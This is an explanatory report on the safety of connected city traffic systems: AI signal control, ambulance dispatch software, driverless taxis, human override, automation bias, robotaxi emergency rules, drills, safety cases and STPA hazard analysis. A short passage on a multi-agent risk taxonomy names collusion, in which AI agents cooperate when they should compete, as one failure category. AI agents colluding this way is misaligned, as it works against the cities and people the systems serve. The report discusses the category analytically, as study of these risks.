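Shanghai's city operations centre combines 185 systems and 730 applications from 50 departments, according to Wang and colleagues, but the traffic police run the AI agent that adjusts the signals. The agent often works on small groups of junctions. At Wanhangdu Road and Yuyuan Road, an upstream signal now releases vehicles in batches so that they don't overfill the street ahead, Xinhua reports. Around Changhai Hospital, the police coordinated 20 junctions, and speeds reportedly rose by 13.2% even though traffic grew by 14.9%. Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that at one of these junctions, a lane that changes direction with demand raised the average speed from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h. These official figures lack comparison streets, but they suggest that coordinating a neighbourhood can solve a local problem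 without a program that controls the whole city.

Beijing's Haidian system shows how a local limit can reduce the effect of a central mistake. The system can produce about 200 sets of signal timings within 50 seconds, but it lengthens a green light by no more than 15 seconds, according to People's Daily Online. Suppose a faulty central system moves those 15 seconds from the main road to the side street in every cycle of the worked example. Only 14 of the 20 vehicles that arrive on the main road each cycle can then get through, and a 300-metre block fills in about seven minutes. Because the limit only delays the jam, the junction also needs a rule for dropping the adjustment, for instance after three cycles in a row or when the queue reaches the middle of the block.

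New York is trying a much looser connection that lets the fire department test emergency strategies without harming anyone. Researchers and the department built a traffic model for trying out strategies before changing anything on the streets, according to NYU Tandon. The department has good reason to look for improvements, because its average response to medical emergencies slowed from about 10.4 minutes in 2015 to nearly 13.7 in 2023.

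### Testing a taxonomy of multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways automated systems can fail together: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including destabilising dynamics, in which systems that adapt to one another produce feedback loops.

**Miscoordination** means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues had two language models choose how to make way for emergency vehicles. They had trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, a convention they attribute to India. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while the same models without this training failed in 2. These were old general-purpose models, so the failure rate does not show how often today's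 robotaxis would fail. It would still be useful to check whether driverless cars from different companies make way in compatible directions. Fox River Grove also fits this category, because the railway and the state both wanted vehicles off the tracks but understood the warning time differently.

**Conflict** here means that agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Braess's paradox is an example, since every driver loses six minutes. But when an ambulance gets a green light and other drivers wait, there may be no alternative that is better for everybody. Better coordination cannot remove that kind of trade-off.

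The two navigation providers that pass their tests alone but fail together are an example of destabilising dynamics. In a simple loop like this, an assessor can predict the failure by adding up the two providers' reactions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic about simple loops when it argues that tests of single agents cannot predict such effects.

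Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour passes a threshold. For example, US markets briefly halted trading during the 2010 flash crash. Returning traffic signals to a stored plan is similar. Pausing vehicles is different, because stopped vehicles were the problem in San Francisco and Wuhan.

None of the failures examined so far is clearly a case of collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete. The taxonomy is also little help with faults inside one system, such as London's dispatch software in 1992. It works best as a list of questions to ask about each pair of systems, and assessors cannot use it to estimate how likely a failure is.

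### Who sets the weights

A city wants low average delay, fast ambulances even in the worst case, short waits for pedestrians and fair treatment of neighbourhoods. No arrangement can minimise all four at once. Suppose that the main road in the worked example carries 800 vehicles an hour and the side street 300, that vehicles arrive evenly, and that pedestrians need 12 seconds to cross the main road while the side street has green. All times are in seconds:

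| Green for main road / side street | Average driver delay | Delay on the side street | Longest pedestrian wait to cross the main road | Longest red an ambulance could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 18 | 16 | 35 | 84 | 72 |
| 50 / 28 | 19 | 26 | 74 | 62 |
| 44 / 34 | 21 | 21 | 68 | 56 |

Software that minimises average delay would choose the first plan, in which side-street drivers wait almost four times as long as those on the main road. Preemption would shorten the ambulance's wait under any plan, but it would delay other road users.

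Now suppose the software multiplies the longest pedestrian wait by a weight and adds the average driver delay. With a weight of 0.2 it picks the first plan, with 0.3 the second, and with 0.5 the third. The weight determines how much pedestrians' waiting counts relative to drivers' delay, but few residents would notice it in a settings file. If the systems are separate, whoever controls the timings still has to make this choice.

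Hard limits are easier to understand and check. A 75-second limit on pedestrian waits rules out the first plan, and the second has the lowest average delay of the remaining plans. But limits can become impossible to meet. A 70-second limit leaves only the third plan, which gives the main road too little green time if 1,000 vehicles an hour arrive. The city therefore has to decide in advance which limit to relax first. Elected officials or a public authority should make that decision and publish it, because a supplier has no mandate to choose between neighbourhoods.

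### When to connect more closely

A city doesn't need the same arrangement everywhere. A railway crossing and the signals next to it need a tight connection because an approaching train leaves only seconds to clear the tracks. That connection can be narrow, with one message and two owners who test it together. Connecting the crossing to the city's route guidance as well would add ways to fail without clearing the tracks any sooner.

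Closer connection makes sense when:

- one system causes measured harm to another, and a simple limit removes too little of it;
- the data are accurate and arrive faster than traffic changes;
- one organisation can answer for the joint decision;
- each part can run safely for hours after the centre fails, and the owners have tested this on a busy day.

Looser connection is better when the owners have not agreed on their objectives, when a supplier can change its software without notice, or when the only evidence for the expected gain comes from simulations. It is also better for systems that already run close to capacity, because they would have little time to recover from a mistake made centrally.

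A city that is unsure can start by sharing data, then let the centre give advice, and only later let it send commands to a few junctions. Each step should last long enough to include a major event or a storm, and similar streets should keep the old arrangement for comparison. The city should also remain able to go back a step, which means maintaining the old equipment and paying staff who know how to use it.

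## Keeping people able to take control

Going back a step works only if somebody can still take over. That person must notice the problem, understand it, and have the authority, a working control and enough time to act. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59% of the time. In an emergency they are rarely independent, because one blackout can cut off alarms, phones and signal links together.

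### How an override is lost

Staff may not notice a problem that triggers no alarm. In Montgomery County, the lights stayed on but with the wrong timings, so an alarm for dark signals would not have gone off.

They may also notice a problem without understanding it, like the engineers who called their adaptive signals a black box. A police officer who finds a stopped car first needs to know whether its driving system is still on. In October 2026, the US road safety agency proposed a standard for cyan lamps that mark a vehicle as automated, partly to help first responders. Manufacturers would not have to fit the lamps, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

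Even within one organisation, staff can lack the authority to take control. London's ambulance allocators knew how to correct the dispatch software in October 1992, but managers had told them to use only the crews it proposed.

A hotline works as a control only if somebody answers it, and one call to Waymo's hotline during San Francisco's blackout lasted 53 minutes. A night-shift dispatcher who can't get through can't rely on the mayor to reach the company instead.

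Time is the easiest condition to calculate. In the first worked example, a navigation app's diverted traffic filled the side street in 14 minutes. Suppose staff need 5 minutes to notice the queue, 4 to trace it to the app, 10 to reach the right person at the company and 3 to have the route withdrawn. The override then takes 22 minutes, which is 8 minutes too late. A named contact who answers within 2 minutes cuts the total to 14, and adding a queue alarm that goes off after 2 minutes cuts it to 11. Drivers who already have the old advice will keep arriving for a while, so even 11 minutes leaves little margin.

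### The order in which signals fall back

Signals have several fallback modes, and each needs less equipment than the one before:

| Mode | What the street loses | What the junction needs on site |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control | Nothing | Working detectors and a link to the centre or neighbouring junctions |
| Stored coordinated plan | Adjustment to unusual traffic | Plans for each period, a weekly schedule and an accurate clock |
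| Isolated operation | Coordination with neighbouring signals | Green limits, pedestrian and clearing times, and either detectors or a fixed plan |
| Flashing | Separate greens, pedestrian signals and usually preemption | Power and an independent monitor that can force the signals to flash |
| Dark, with police control | All signals | Trained officers, radios, temporary stop signs and a list of priority junctions |

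A junction may skip some of these steps. If the monitor detects green lights for conflicting movements, it forces the signals to flash immediately, whatever mode they were in. If the power fails and there is no backup battery, the signals go straight to dark.

In isolated operation, the junction in the worked example can still pass 880 vehicles an hour on the main road and 680 on the side street. But main-road vehicles no longer tend to arrive during the green, so about half meet a red light. The junction also keeps its pedestrian crossing times and can still respond to a train, as long as the railway's circuit runs directly to the roadside cabinet.

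Flashing the lights is much more disruptive. If they flash red in all directions, drivers have to stop and take turns. Suppose each approach releases one vehicle every 8 seconds, or 450 an hour. With 800 vehicles an hour arriving on the main road and 600 on the side street, the queues grow by 350 and 150 an hour. The 300-metre block on the main road fills in about 7 minutes and the 200-metre block on the side street in about 11. Pedestrians have to judge for themselves when to cross, and vehicles queuing over a railway crossing get no green light to clear the tracks.

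A dark junction without an officer is worse still, especially at night, when drivers may not see the junction. An officer can give each road long turns and may move almost as much traffic as the signal normally can, but has to stand in traffic and needs a radio to coordinate with the next junction.

### How many officers it takes

Suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic lights at 150 junctions. The city has marked 30 of them as priorities because their queues could block a hospital, a railway crossing or a main bus route. Ten of these are large and need two officers each, and the other 20 need one each, so 40 officers must be on duty at once. If a fifth of the officers are resting at any time, the city needs 50 in total.

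Sixty officers are on duty, but the emergency plan already assigns 35 of them to other work. The remaining 25 can fill 20 posts, which is enough for the large junctions but leaves the 20 smaller ones unstaffed. If officers called in from home need 90 minutes to arrive, batteries lasting two or three hours would keep the signals at those smaller junctions working until then. Without batteries, queues would spill back long before the officers arrived.

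### What automation does to its supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people struggle to take over from machines. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators the rest, which tend to be the hardest. They also expect operators to step in when the automation fails, but operators lose their skill because they rarely practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

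If a city control room with 12 operators has two serious overrides a year, and one operator handles each, an operator faces one only every six years on average.

Later experiments measured how well people supervise automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch missed very few failures, so the other tasks were part of the reason the volunteers missed so many.

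Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some students in a simulated cockpit an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When its advice was wrong, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

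These percentages come from simulated flying and may not apply to a traffic control room. But *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), found both problems in experts as well as beginners. It concluded that instructions and simple practice do not remove them, so a control room cannot rely on a sign telling operators to stay alert.

There is less evidence from real control rooms, and most of it is observational. *Situation Awareness in Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Blandford and Wong, 2004) describes how allocators at one of the world's largest ambulance services build and maintain a mental picture of the situation. An allocator who only approves the software's proposals has less reason to maintain that picture, though the study did not test this.

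A city can give its staff practice by having each operator run a few junctions by hand for an hour every month, at a time when mistakes do little harm. Supervisors can also show a wrong recommendation on a training screen and record who catches it.

### When intervention makes things worse

People make mistakes too. An operator who reacts to a queue that was about to clear may send the traffic somewhere worse. Even a good manual change disrupts the signals while they move to the new plan. If each change takes three 90-second transition cycles, an operator who changes the plan every 10 minutes keeps the signals in transition 45% of the time.

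The override rate alone doesn't show whether staff are intervening too often. Suppose dispatch software makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and staff override 50. A review finds that 30 overrides improved the outcome and 20 made it worse. The reviewers also check a random sample of 95 of the 950 accepted recommendations and find 4 that staff should have rejected, which suggests about 40 among all 950. Staff therefore caught 30 of roughly 70 bad recommendations, and 40% of their overrides made the outcome worse.

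Two control rooms could each override 5% of the software's recommendations, even if only one of them catches every bad recommendation. An assessor should therefore ask for both the override rate and the share of bad recommendations that staff caught, along with how long each override took. A rate that drops to almost zero may mean the software has improved or staff have stopped checking. Rewarding staff for low rates would encourage them to stop checking, while rewarding high rates would lead to needless changes.

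### Authority over systems the city doesn't own

To influence navigation apps and robotaxis, a city has to rely on agreements, permits or powers that the state has granted.

Planned events leave time to negotiate. For San Francisco's Fleet Week in October 2026, the city's transport agency announced that robotaxis could not enter part of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Taxis and ordinary ride-hailing cars could still enter.

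San Diego had much less say in whether robotaxis came at all. California's utilities commission approved Waymo's service there despite a formal protest from the local transit operator, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). In September 2026, the council passed a resolution asking the state for more local control and urging companies to avoid bike lanes. Waymo called the resolution premature and said it had trained nearly 300 local first responders.

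The state can act faster and with more force. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, calling its freeway driving an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). City staff who want such an order need to know whom to call at the DMV and what evidence to send.

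### What responders can demand from a driverless fleet

The rules differ widely between states:

| Rule | What a responder can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, since 1 July 2026 | Call the company's emergency hotline | A person answers within 30 seconds |
| | Speak to remote staff through a device in the vehicle | A person answers within 30 seconds |
| | Have staff immobilise the vehicle, move it as directed or let the responder move it | None for the move itself |
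| | Order a fleet to leave or avoid an area | The company instructs its vehicles within 2 minutes |
| California, from 1 July 2028 | Call out a local technician who can move or tow the vehicle | Immediate dispatch; the DMV has yet to set arrival times |
| Texas, enforceable since 28 May 2026 | Contact a company specialist and follow the company's plan for moving or towing the vehicle | None in the statute |
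| Federal letter of 8 July 2026 | Nothing new | None for responders |

In California, the current powers come from section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw publishes in full. Hotline staff must know the situation of all the company's vehicles on public roads. If a vehicle has a built-in override that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the override and training. That clause does not name paramedics, but they can use the hotline and the voice link. The statute does not require the voice link or override access for heavy commercial trucks.

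California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes, but sets no deadline for the last vehicle to leave. An earlier draft of the regulations, in California DMV (2026), would have banned driverless vehicles from the area until the agency that issued the order lifted it. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, according to the California DMV's statement of reasons.

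The California DMV's own summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), sounds stricter than the adopted wording. It states that vehicles inside the area must exit, no others may enter, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. An assessor should still plan around the adopted wording. A dispatcher might need one minute to send the order, and the company might use its full two minutes. A car 400 metres inside the area would then need about 96 seconds to drive out at 15 km/h. The total is more than four and a half minutes on an open road, and a car stuck in a queue may take far longer.

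The city also has to prepare. After an official asks to start issuing these orders, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information, so a city that first asks during a fire may be too late. Each order must state where it applies and how long it lasts, and somebody has to extend it if the emergency continues.

Conklin (2026) points out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that robotaxi companies had no duty to send anyone to the scene before a new law, SB 1246. San Francisco's emergency management director told the March hearing that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Futurism. Waymo replied that responders had asked to be able to move its cars by hand, and that it did not want this to become the default.

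The governor signed SB 1246 in September 2026, but its requirements, listed in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), do not start until July 2028. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, which addresses the overload in San Francisco. In a fleetwide failure, they must immediately tell dispatchers the location and condition of their vehicles. Traffic and parking officers will also count as emergency response officials, so more city staff will be able to use the hotline.

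Companies must also acknowledge, within two minutes, each order to leave an area, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Cities can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. This penalty would cover the 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco, but a crew fighting a fire needs the lane clear much sooner, so a city should not adopt 30 minutes as its target for clearing vehicles.

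In Texas, a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver needs state authorisation and must file a plan for first responders. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires the plan to explain how to reach a support specialist, how to remove and tow the vehicle, and how to tell whether the driving system is on. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) publishes 18 such plans from 16 companies. A fire crew may meet vehicles from several of these companies, so dispatchers should keep the phone numbers and towing steps in one place.

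To apply for the authorisation, the company confirms in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. The vehicles do not take a driving test, and the state must approve any application that meets the requirements. Cities may not add rules, though local police can enforce traffic law against the vehicles.

Withdrawing a company's authorisation because of dangerous driving is slow. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must first give the company notice and a reasonable period to correct the problem. If the company fails to do so, the department issues a decision, which may not take effect for another 20 days if the company requests a review. By contrast, the department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents.

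The threshold for action is also high. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) states that the department can act only if the driving could cause serious bodily injury. It might not be able to act against a car that delays a fire engine if nobody is likely to be hurt. In March 2026, before companies needed authorisation, a stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another street, Futurism reports. A plan on file would not necessarily have cleared the street any faster.

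**Federal demands.** In a July 2026 letter to developers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told developers to fix this immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It also warned that it would use its enforcement powers against any that did not address significant safety concerns.

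The letter contains no count of incidents. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that first responders in San Francisco and Austin had told regulators the fleets' performance was "backsliding", but this is also an impression, not a measured trend. A bill in Congress would require a 24-hour hotline and federal performance standards, though Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance before the current Congress ends.

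### A drill for the whole chain

The drill should take place on a weekday evening with the staff already on shift. Engineers disconnect six junctions from the central computer, and the exercise leader simulates a signal failure at 30 others on paper. Each fleet operator parks a car across a lane on a closed street, where an ambulance crew is waiting to get through.

| Minutes from start | Who acts | Channel | What has to happen | What observers record |
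|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signal operator | Control-room alarm | The operator names the six junctions | Times of the fault, the alarm and the response |
| 5 | Duty engineer | Controllers on site | Each junction runs the right stored plan | Plan in use and clock error |
| 6 | Dispatcher | Fleet hotlines | A person answers each call within 30 seconds | Ringing time, and time until somebody can act |
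| 8 | Dispatcher and fleet operators | Agreed channel for area orders | Each company instructs its fleet within 2 minutes of the order | Times of the order, the instruction and the last vehicle's exit |
| 10 | Ambulance crew | Voice link in each parked car | Remote staff answer within 30 seconds and move the car | Time when the lane is clear |
| 12 | Traffic manager | Named contact at each navigation company | The app stops sending drivers to the closed street | Time of the request and of the first changed route |
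| 25 | Police supervisor | Radio | Officers reach the priority junctions | Arrival times and posts left empty |

The 30-second and two-minute limits come from California law. A city elsewhere would need to write them into a permit or contract, and should set the other deadlines from its own queue calculations. Nobody may call an executive's personal number during the drill. Halfway through, the exercise leader should take away one communication channel, such as the main phone line, without warning. If a step misses its deadline, its owner fixes the cause and the city repeats the step with a different shift, because the first shift now knows what to expect.

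## Making the safety case and keeping it valid

A successful drill is one piece of evidence. A safety case is the argument that the drill and the other checks together justify running the systems side by side.

A safety case consists of a claim that could be proved wrong, evidence such as logs and test results, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a city claims that ambulances get green lights in time, and its signal logs show that 498 of 500 requests produced a green within 20 seconds. The city still has to explain why those 500 requests represent all ambulance journeys. The logs leave out requests that never reached a signal, so a dead detector would make the system look more reliable than it is. Engineers can check for this by comparing the logs with the ambulances' GPS records.

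Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had flown for 30 years. Reviewers should therefore look for evidence against each claim and record what they find in the safety case.

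### The top of a case for one city

Suppose a city wants to add predictive signal control at 40 junctions. The new software forecasts traffic a few minutes ahead and adjusts the green times. The ambulance service already uses automated dispatch, and a company runs 800 driverless taxis on the same streets. The top claim could be:

*From March to August, predictive control of these 40 junctions will cause no more serious injuries and no longer delays to emergency crews than the stored signal plans, with the present dispatch software and no more than 800 driverless taxis.*

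If the company adds a hundred taxis, the claim no longer covers the situation. "No worse than before" is also a weak standard if the old arrangement was dangerous, so the city should add fixed limits, such as a maximum time that any junction may hold up an ambulance. Several narrower claims then support the top one:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know what the 40 junctions depend on | Dependency inventory and disconnection tests | A disconnected input affects a system that the inventory does not link to it |
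| Signals and route guidance settle after a disturbance | Measured reactions and a joint simulation | Swings in traffic that keep their size or grow |
| Faulty data do not jam the district | Detector and overload tests | A blocked junction that the stored plan would have kept clear |
| Emergency crews get through | Signal logs matched with GPS records, and a dispatch replay | A crew that waits longer than the fixed limit |
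| The taxis do not block streets together | Tests of network loss, request surges and mass retrieval | A taxi still in a traffic lane after the deadline |
| People can take control in time | Override drills with different shifts | A missed deadline that recurs after the repair |

All six claims could be true and the city could still have overlooked a danger. To reduce that risk, the team needs a method that starts from the harm and works backwards.

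### Hazard analysis step by step

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is such a method. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for accidents in which parts interact dangerously even though none has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars on ferries, where parked cars move with their engines off. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

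**Losses.** The team first asks everyone with a stake in the system which outcomes they will not accept. For the city, these include deaths and injuries on the street, and deaths because help came too late.

**Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The system's owners must be able to influence it, so an ambulance that cannot move is a hazard here, but a heart attack is not. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards and advise against naming components in them. Starting with "the detector fails", which is only one possible cause, would draw attention away from the others.

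Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, for example, that emergency vehicles must be able to move. If that constraint fails and a crew is stuck, a second constraint requires somebody to notice and clear the way within a set time.

**Control structure.** The team then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In table form, part of the city's diagram would look like this:

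| Controller | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive signal software | Extends or shortens greens | Vehicle counts and emergency requests |
| Dispatch software | Assigns crews and sends requests to signals | Crew positions and status |
| Dispatcher | Orders the taxi fleet out of an area | The company's confirmation and crew reports |
| Fleet software | Sends taxis along routes | Taxi positions and travel times |
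| Traffic manager | Returns junctions to stored plans | Alarms, cameras and phone calls |

Each controller acts on an internal representation of the street, which STPA calls its process model. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that this model may be wrong. In 1992, for example, the process model in London's dispatch software had the wrong positions for many ambulances.

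**Unsafe control actions.** The team asks when each action in the diagram could create a hazard. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's four possibilities: the controller does not take the action, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

**Causes and new constraints.** Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen and why a correct action might have no effect. It then writes a testable constraint against each cause.

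### One green light, worked through

Suppose the predictive software can extend the main road's green by up to 15 seconds. The four questions give the team at least four unsafe cases:

| Way of going wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Not extended | The green ends just before a fire engine on the main road reaches the junction |
| Extended when it should not be | An ambulance is waiting on the side street |
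| Wrong order | The controller accepts the ambulance's request but finishes the extension before acting on it |
| Too long | The side street loses time in every cycle until its queue blocks the junction behind |

In the earlier preemption example, the side street got its green at second 20 and the ambulance crossed at second 42. If the controller finishes a 15-second extension first, the green comes at second 35 and the ambulance crosses at second 57 at the earliest. Four such junctions on one journey would make the patient wait a minute longer.

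The team now looks for causes of the second case, in which the ambulance waits on the side street. A bus may block the line of sight between the ambulance and the detector, or the mobile network may lose the request. The crew's call may have just become urgent while the signal system still lists it as routine. The software may have the correct information but give too much weight to the drivers on the main road. Even if the side street gets a green light on time, a stopped taxi may block the way.

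Another cause involves all three systems. During a fire, a dispatcher orders the taxi fleet out of the area, and 40 taxis leave along the main road. The predictive software forecasts heavy traffic there and extends the green light. An ambulance heading to the fire has to wait at the side street while the taxis pass, even though the dispatcher, the fleet and the signals have all done what they were supposed to do.

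Three constraints would address most of these causes:

- The controller must cancel an extension within one second of accepting an emergency request. Engineers can test this on a workbench by sending a request at each of the 90 seconds in the cycle.
- If the link that carries emergency requests goes silent for ten seconds, the software must stop extending greens on ambulance routes. Engineers test this by unplugging the link.
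- An order that clears taxis from an area must also reach the signal system, which then stops extending greens for the departing taxis wherever they cross an ambulance route. The city can test this in its next joint drill.

Each constraint needs a named owner. The third constraint is the hardest to assign because it requires a new message between the dispatch centre and the traffic department, and both may lack the money or authority to create it alone.

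### What component analysis adds and misses

Traditional methods start from failures. Failure modes and effects analysis lists each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods work well for faults such as dead detectors and flat batteries, and they can produce probabilities. If a detector misses one request in 1,000 and an independent radio link also misses one in 1,000, both miss the same request once in a million requests.

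That calculation leaves out the fire scenario, because the scenario can happen without the detector or the radio link failing. The probabilities can also be far too optimistic. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison so far, STPA found everything the traditional methods found, as well as many more scenarios, and cost much less. In an early comparison, Leveson (2003) judged it more complete than a fault tree. These assessments come from people who developed or teach the method, so a city could run its own trial by having two teams analyse the same junction, one using STPA and the other a traditional method.

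Researchers have applied the method to problems similar to the city's. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) covers vehicles that coordinate their movements. Leveson applied the method to a public water system and included the organisations that run and oversee it, which is a useful model for streets with many owners. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) mentions work on the spacing of aircraft in the US air traffic system. None of these analyses includes traffic signals, ambulance dispatch and a driverless fleet on the same streets.

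STPA does not estimate how often a scenario will occur, and it can miss anything the team leaves out of its diagram. A first draft of the diagram would probably have left out the hospital car park that caused Shanghai's recurring jam. A city needs people from every operator to help draw the diagram, and it still needs component analysis to decide how many spare detectors and batteries to buy.

### Limits that the optimiser cannot change

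Some constraints are too important to leave to software designed to reduce delay. The most dangerous failure is giving two conflicting movements green at once, and signal engineers long ago added an independent device, the conflict monitor, to guard against it. The monitor checks the electrical outputs to the lamps and, if it detects conflicting greens, overrides the controller and forces the signals to flash.

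According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, newer monitors also check for yellow or all-red intervals that are missing or too short, for abnormal voltages, and for the loss of a regular message that the controller is working. The monitor's checks do not depend on how the optimiser works, so a learned controller that nobody can explain gets the same protection against conflicting greens as a fixed timetable.

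Traffic signals behave differently after a fault in different countries. In Texas, they should flash only red in all directions, according to TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*. In the European standard, CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), the failure mode is flashing yellow or no lights. A driverless fleet that has passed its tests in Texas therefore needs new tests in Europe.

The protection can also delay traffic. The junction keeps flashing until a technician repairs it, as Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* explains to residents. In the earlier example, flashing red filled the main road's block with traffic in about seven minutes. The monitor prevents a collision but may cause a queue that blocks an ambulance, so the safety case has to cover both.

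A monitor that measures voltages cannot detect where a lamp is pointing, and Jefferson County warns that strong winds and crashes sometimes turn signal heads towards the wrong traffic. The monitor also cannot detect a timing plan that does harm without breaking a rule. Suppose the optimiser cuts the side street's green from 34 seconds to 26. Only 13 vehicles can then leave in each cycle, while 15 arrive. The 200-metre block fills in about 13 minutes, even though every lamp shows a permitted colour throughout. The long pedestrian phase at Fox River Grove was also a permitted setting.

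Minimum and maximum green times stored in the controller can rule out some harmful plans, but only if the controller applies them to outside commands. According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, some systems check downloaded timings against local limits, while others overwrite the old settings without checking. The handbook is about 20 years old, so the city should find out what its own equipment does. Engineers can test this on a workbench by sending the controller a pedestrian crossing time of three seconds to see whether it rejects it.

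A city can also add a second guard that checks plans instead of lamps. This guard could cancel an adjustment that lasts too long or causes a long queue, as suggested for Beijing's Haidian system. It could also return the junction to its stored plan if the optimiser extends a green during an emergency request. The guard should have its own queue detector, because a fault in a shared one would give both the guard and the optimiser wrong data. The city also needs to test the guard for false alarms, because switching plans every few minutes would keep the signals in transition.

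These devices need regular tests of their own. Toronto Transportation's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) calls for a police officer to direct traffic while technicians confirm that the monitor detects a conflict. The test covers only the monitor's response, so it provides no evidence about the timing plan.

### What a year without failure proves

Suppose the combined systems run for a year without a city-wide failure. If such failures occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). At an average of three failures a year, the chance of a year without one is e^(−3), or about 5%. A year without a failure therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year.

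To rule out a failure rate above one in ten years, the city would need to run the same systems for 30 years without a failure, and no city keeps its software that long. Ten cities could together collect ten failure-free years in a single year, which would rule out a rate above about one failure every three years. But this works only if their systems and streets are alike, and the connections between systems are often unique to one city.

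A quiet year also provides no evidence about dangers that never arose, such as a blackout. Engineers can get that evidence through fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose. Suppose a major power cut happens about once every five years, and the team runs 59 varied simulations of one without gridlock. If gridlock followed 5% of power cuts, the chance of 59 clean runs would be 0.95^59, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, gridlock therefore follows fewer than one power cut in 20, so power cuts cause gridlock less than once a century.

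That calculation is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. If the simulator is wrongly programmed so that every taxi finds a parking space, all 59,000 runs will contain the same error. Engineers can reduce this problem by connecting real signal controllers to the simulator and by checking its predictions against a smaller, real outage.

A city might hold only one or two joint exercises a year, so they add little statistical evidence. They are useful for finding problems that the simulator leaves out, such as an outdated phone number, a dispatcher who does not know the procedure, or two companies that draw the closed area differently.

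### Who requires what

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and regulates them in Articles 8 to 27, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Two of the listed uses matter here: safety components in road traffic, and the handling of emergency calls and dispatch. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain where the boundaries lie. Applied to the systems in a city, they suggest the following:

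| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights from live data | Yes, if the road authority or operator counts as critical |
| Traffic analysis that triggers no changes itself | No |
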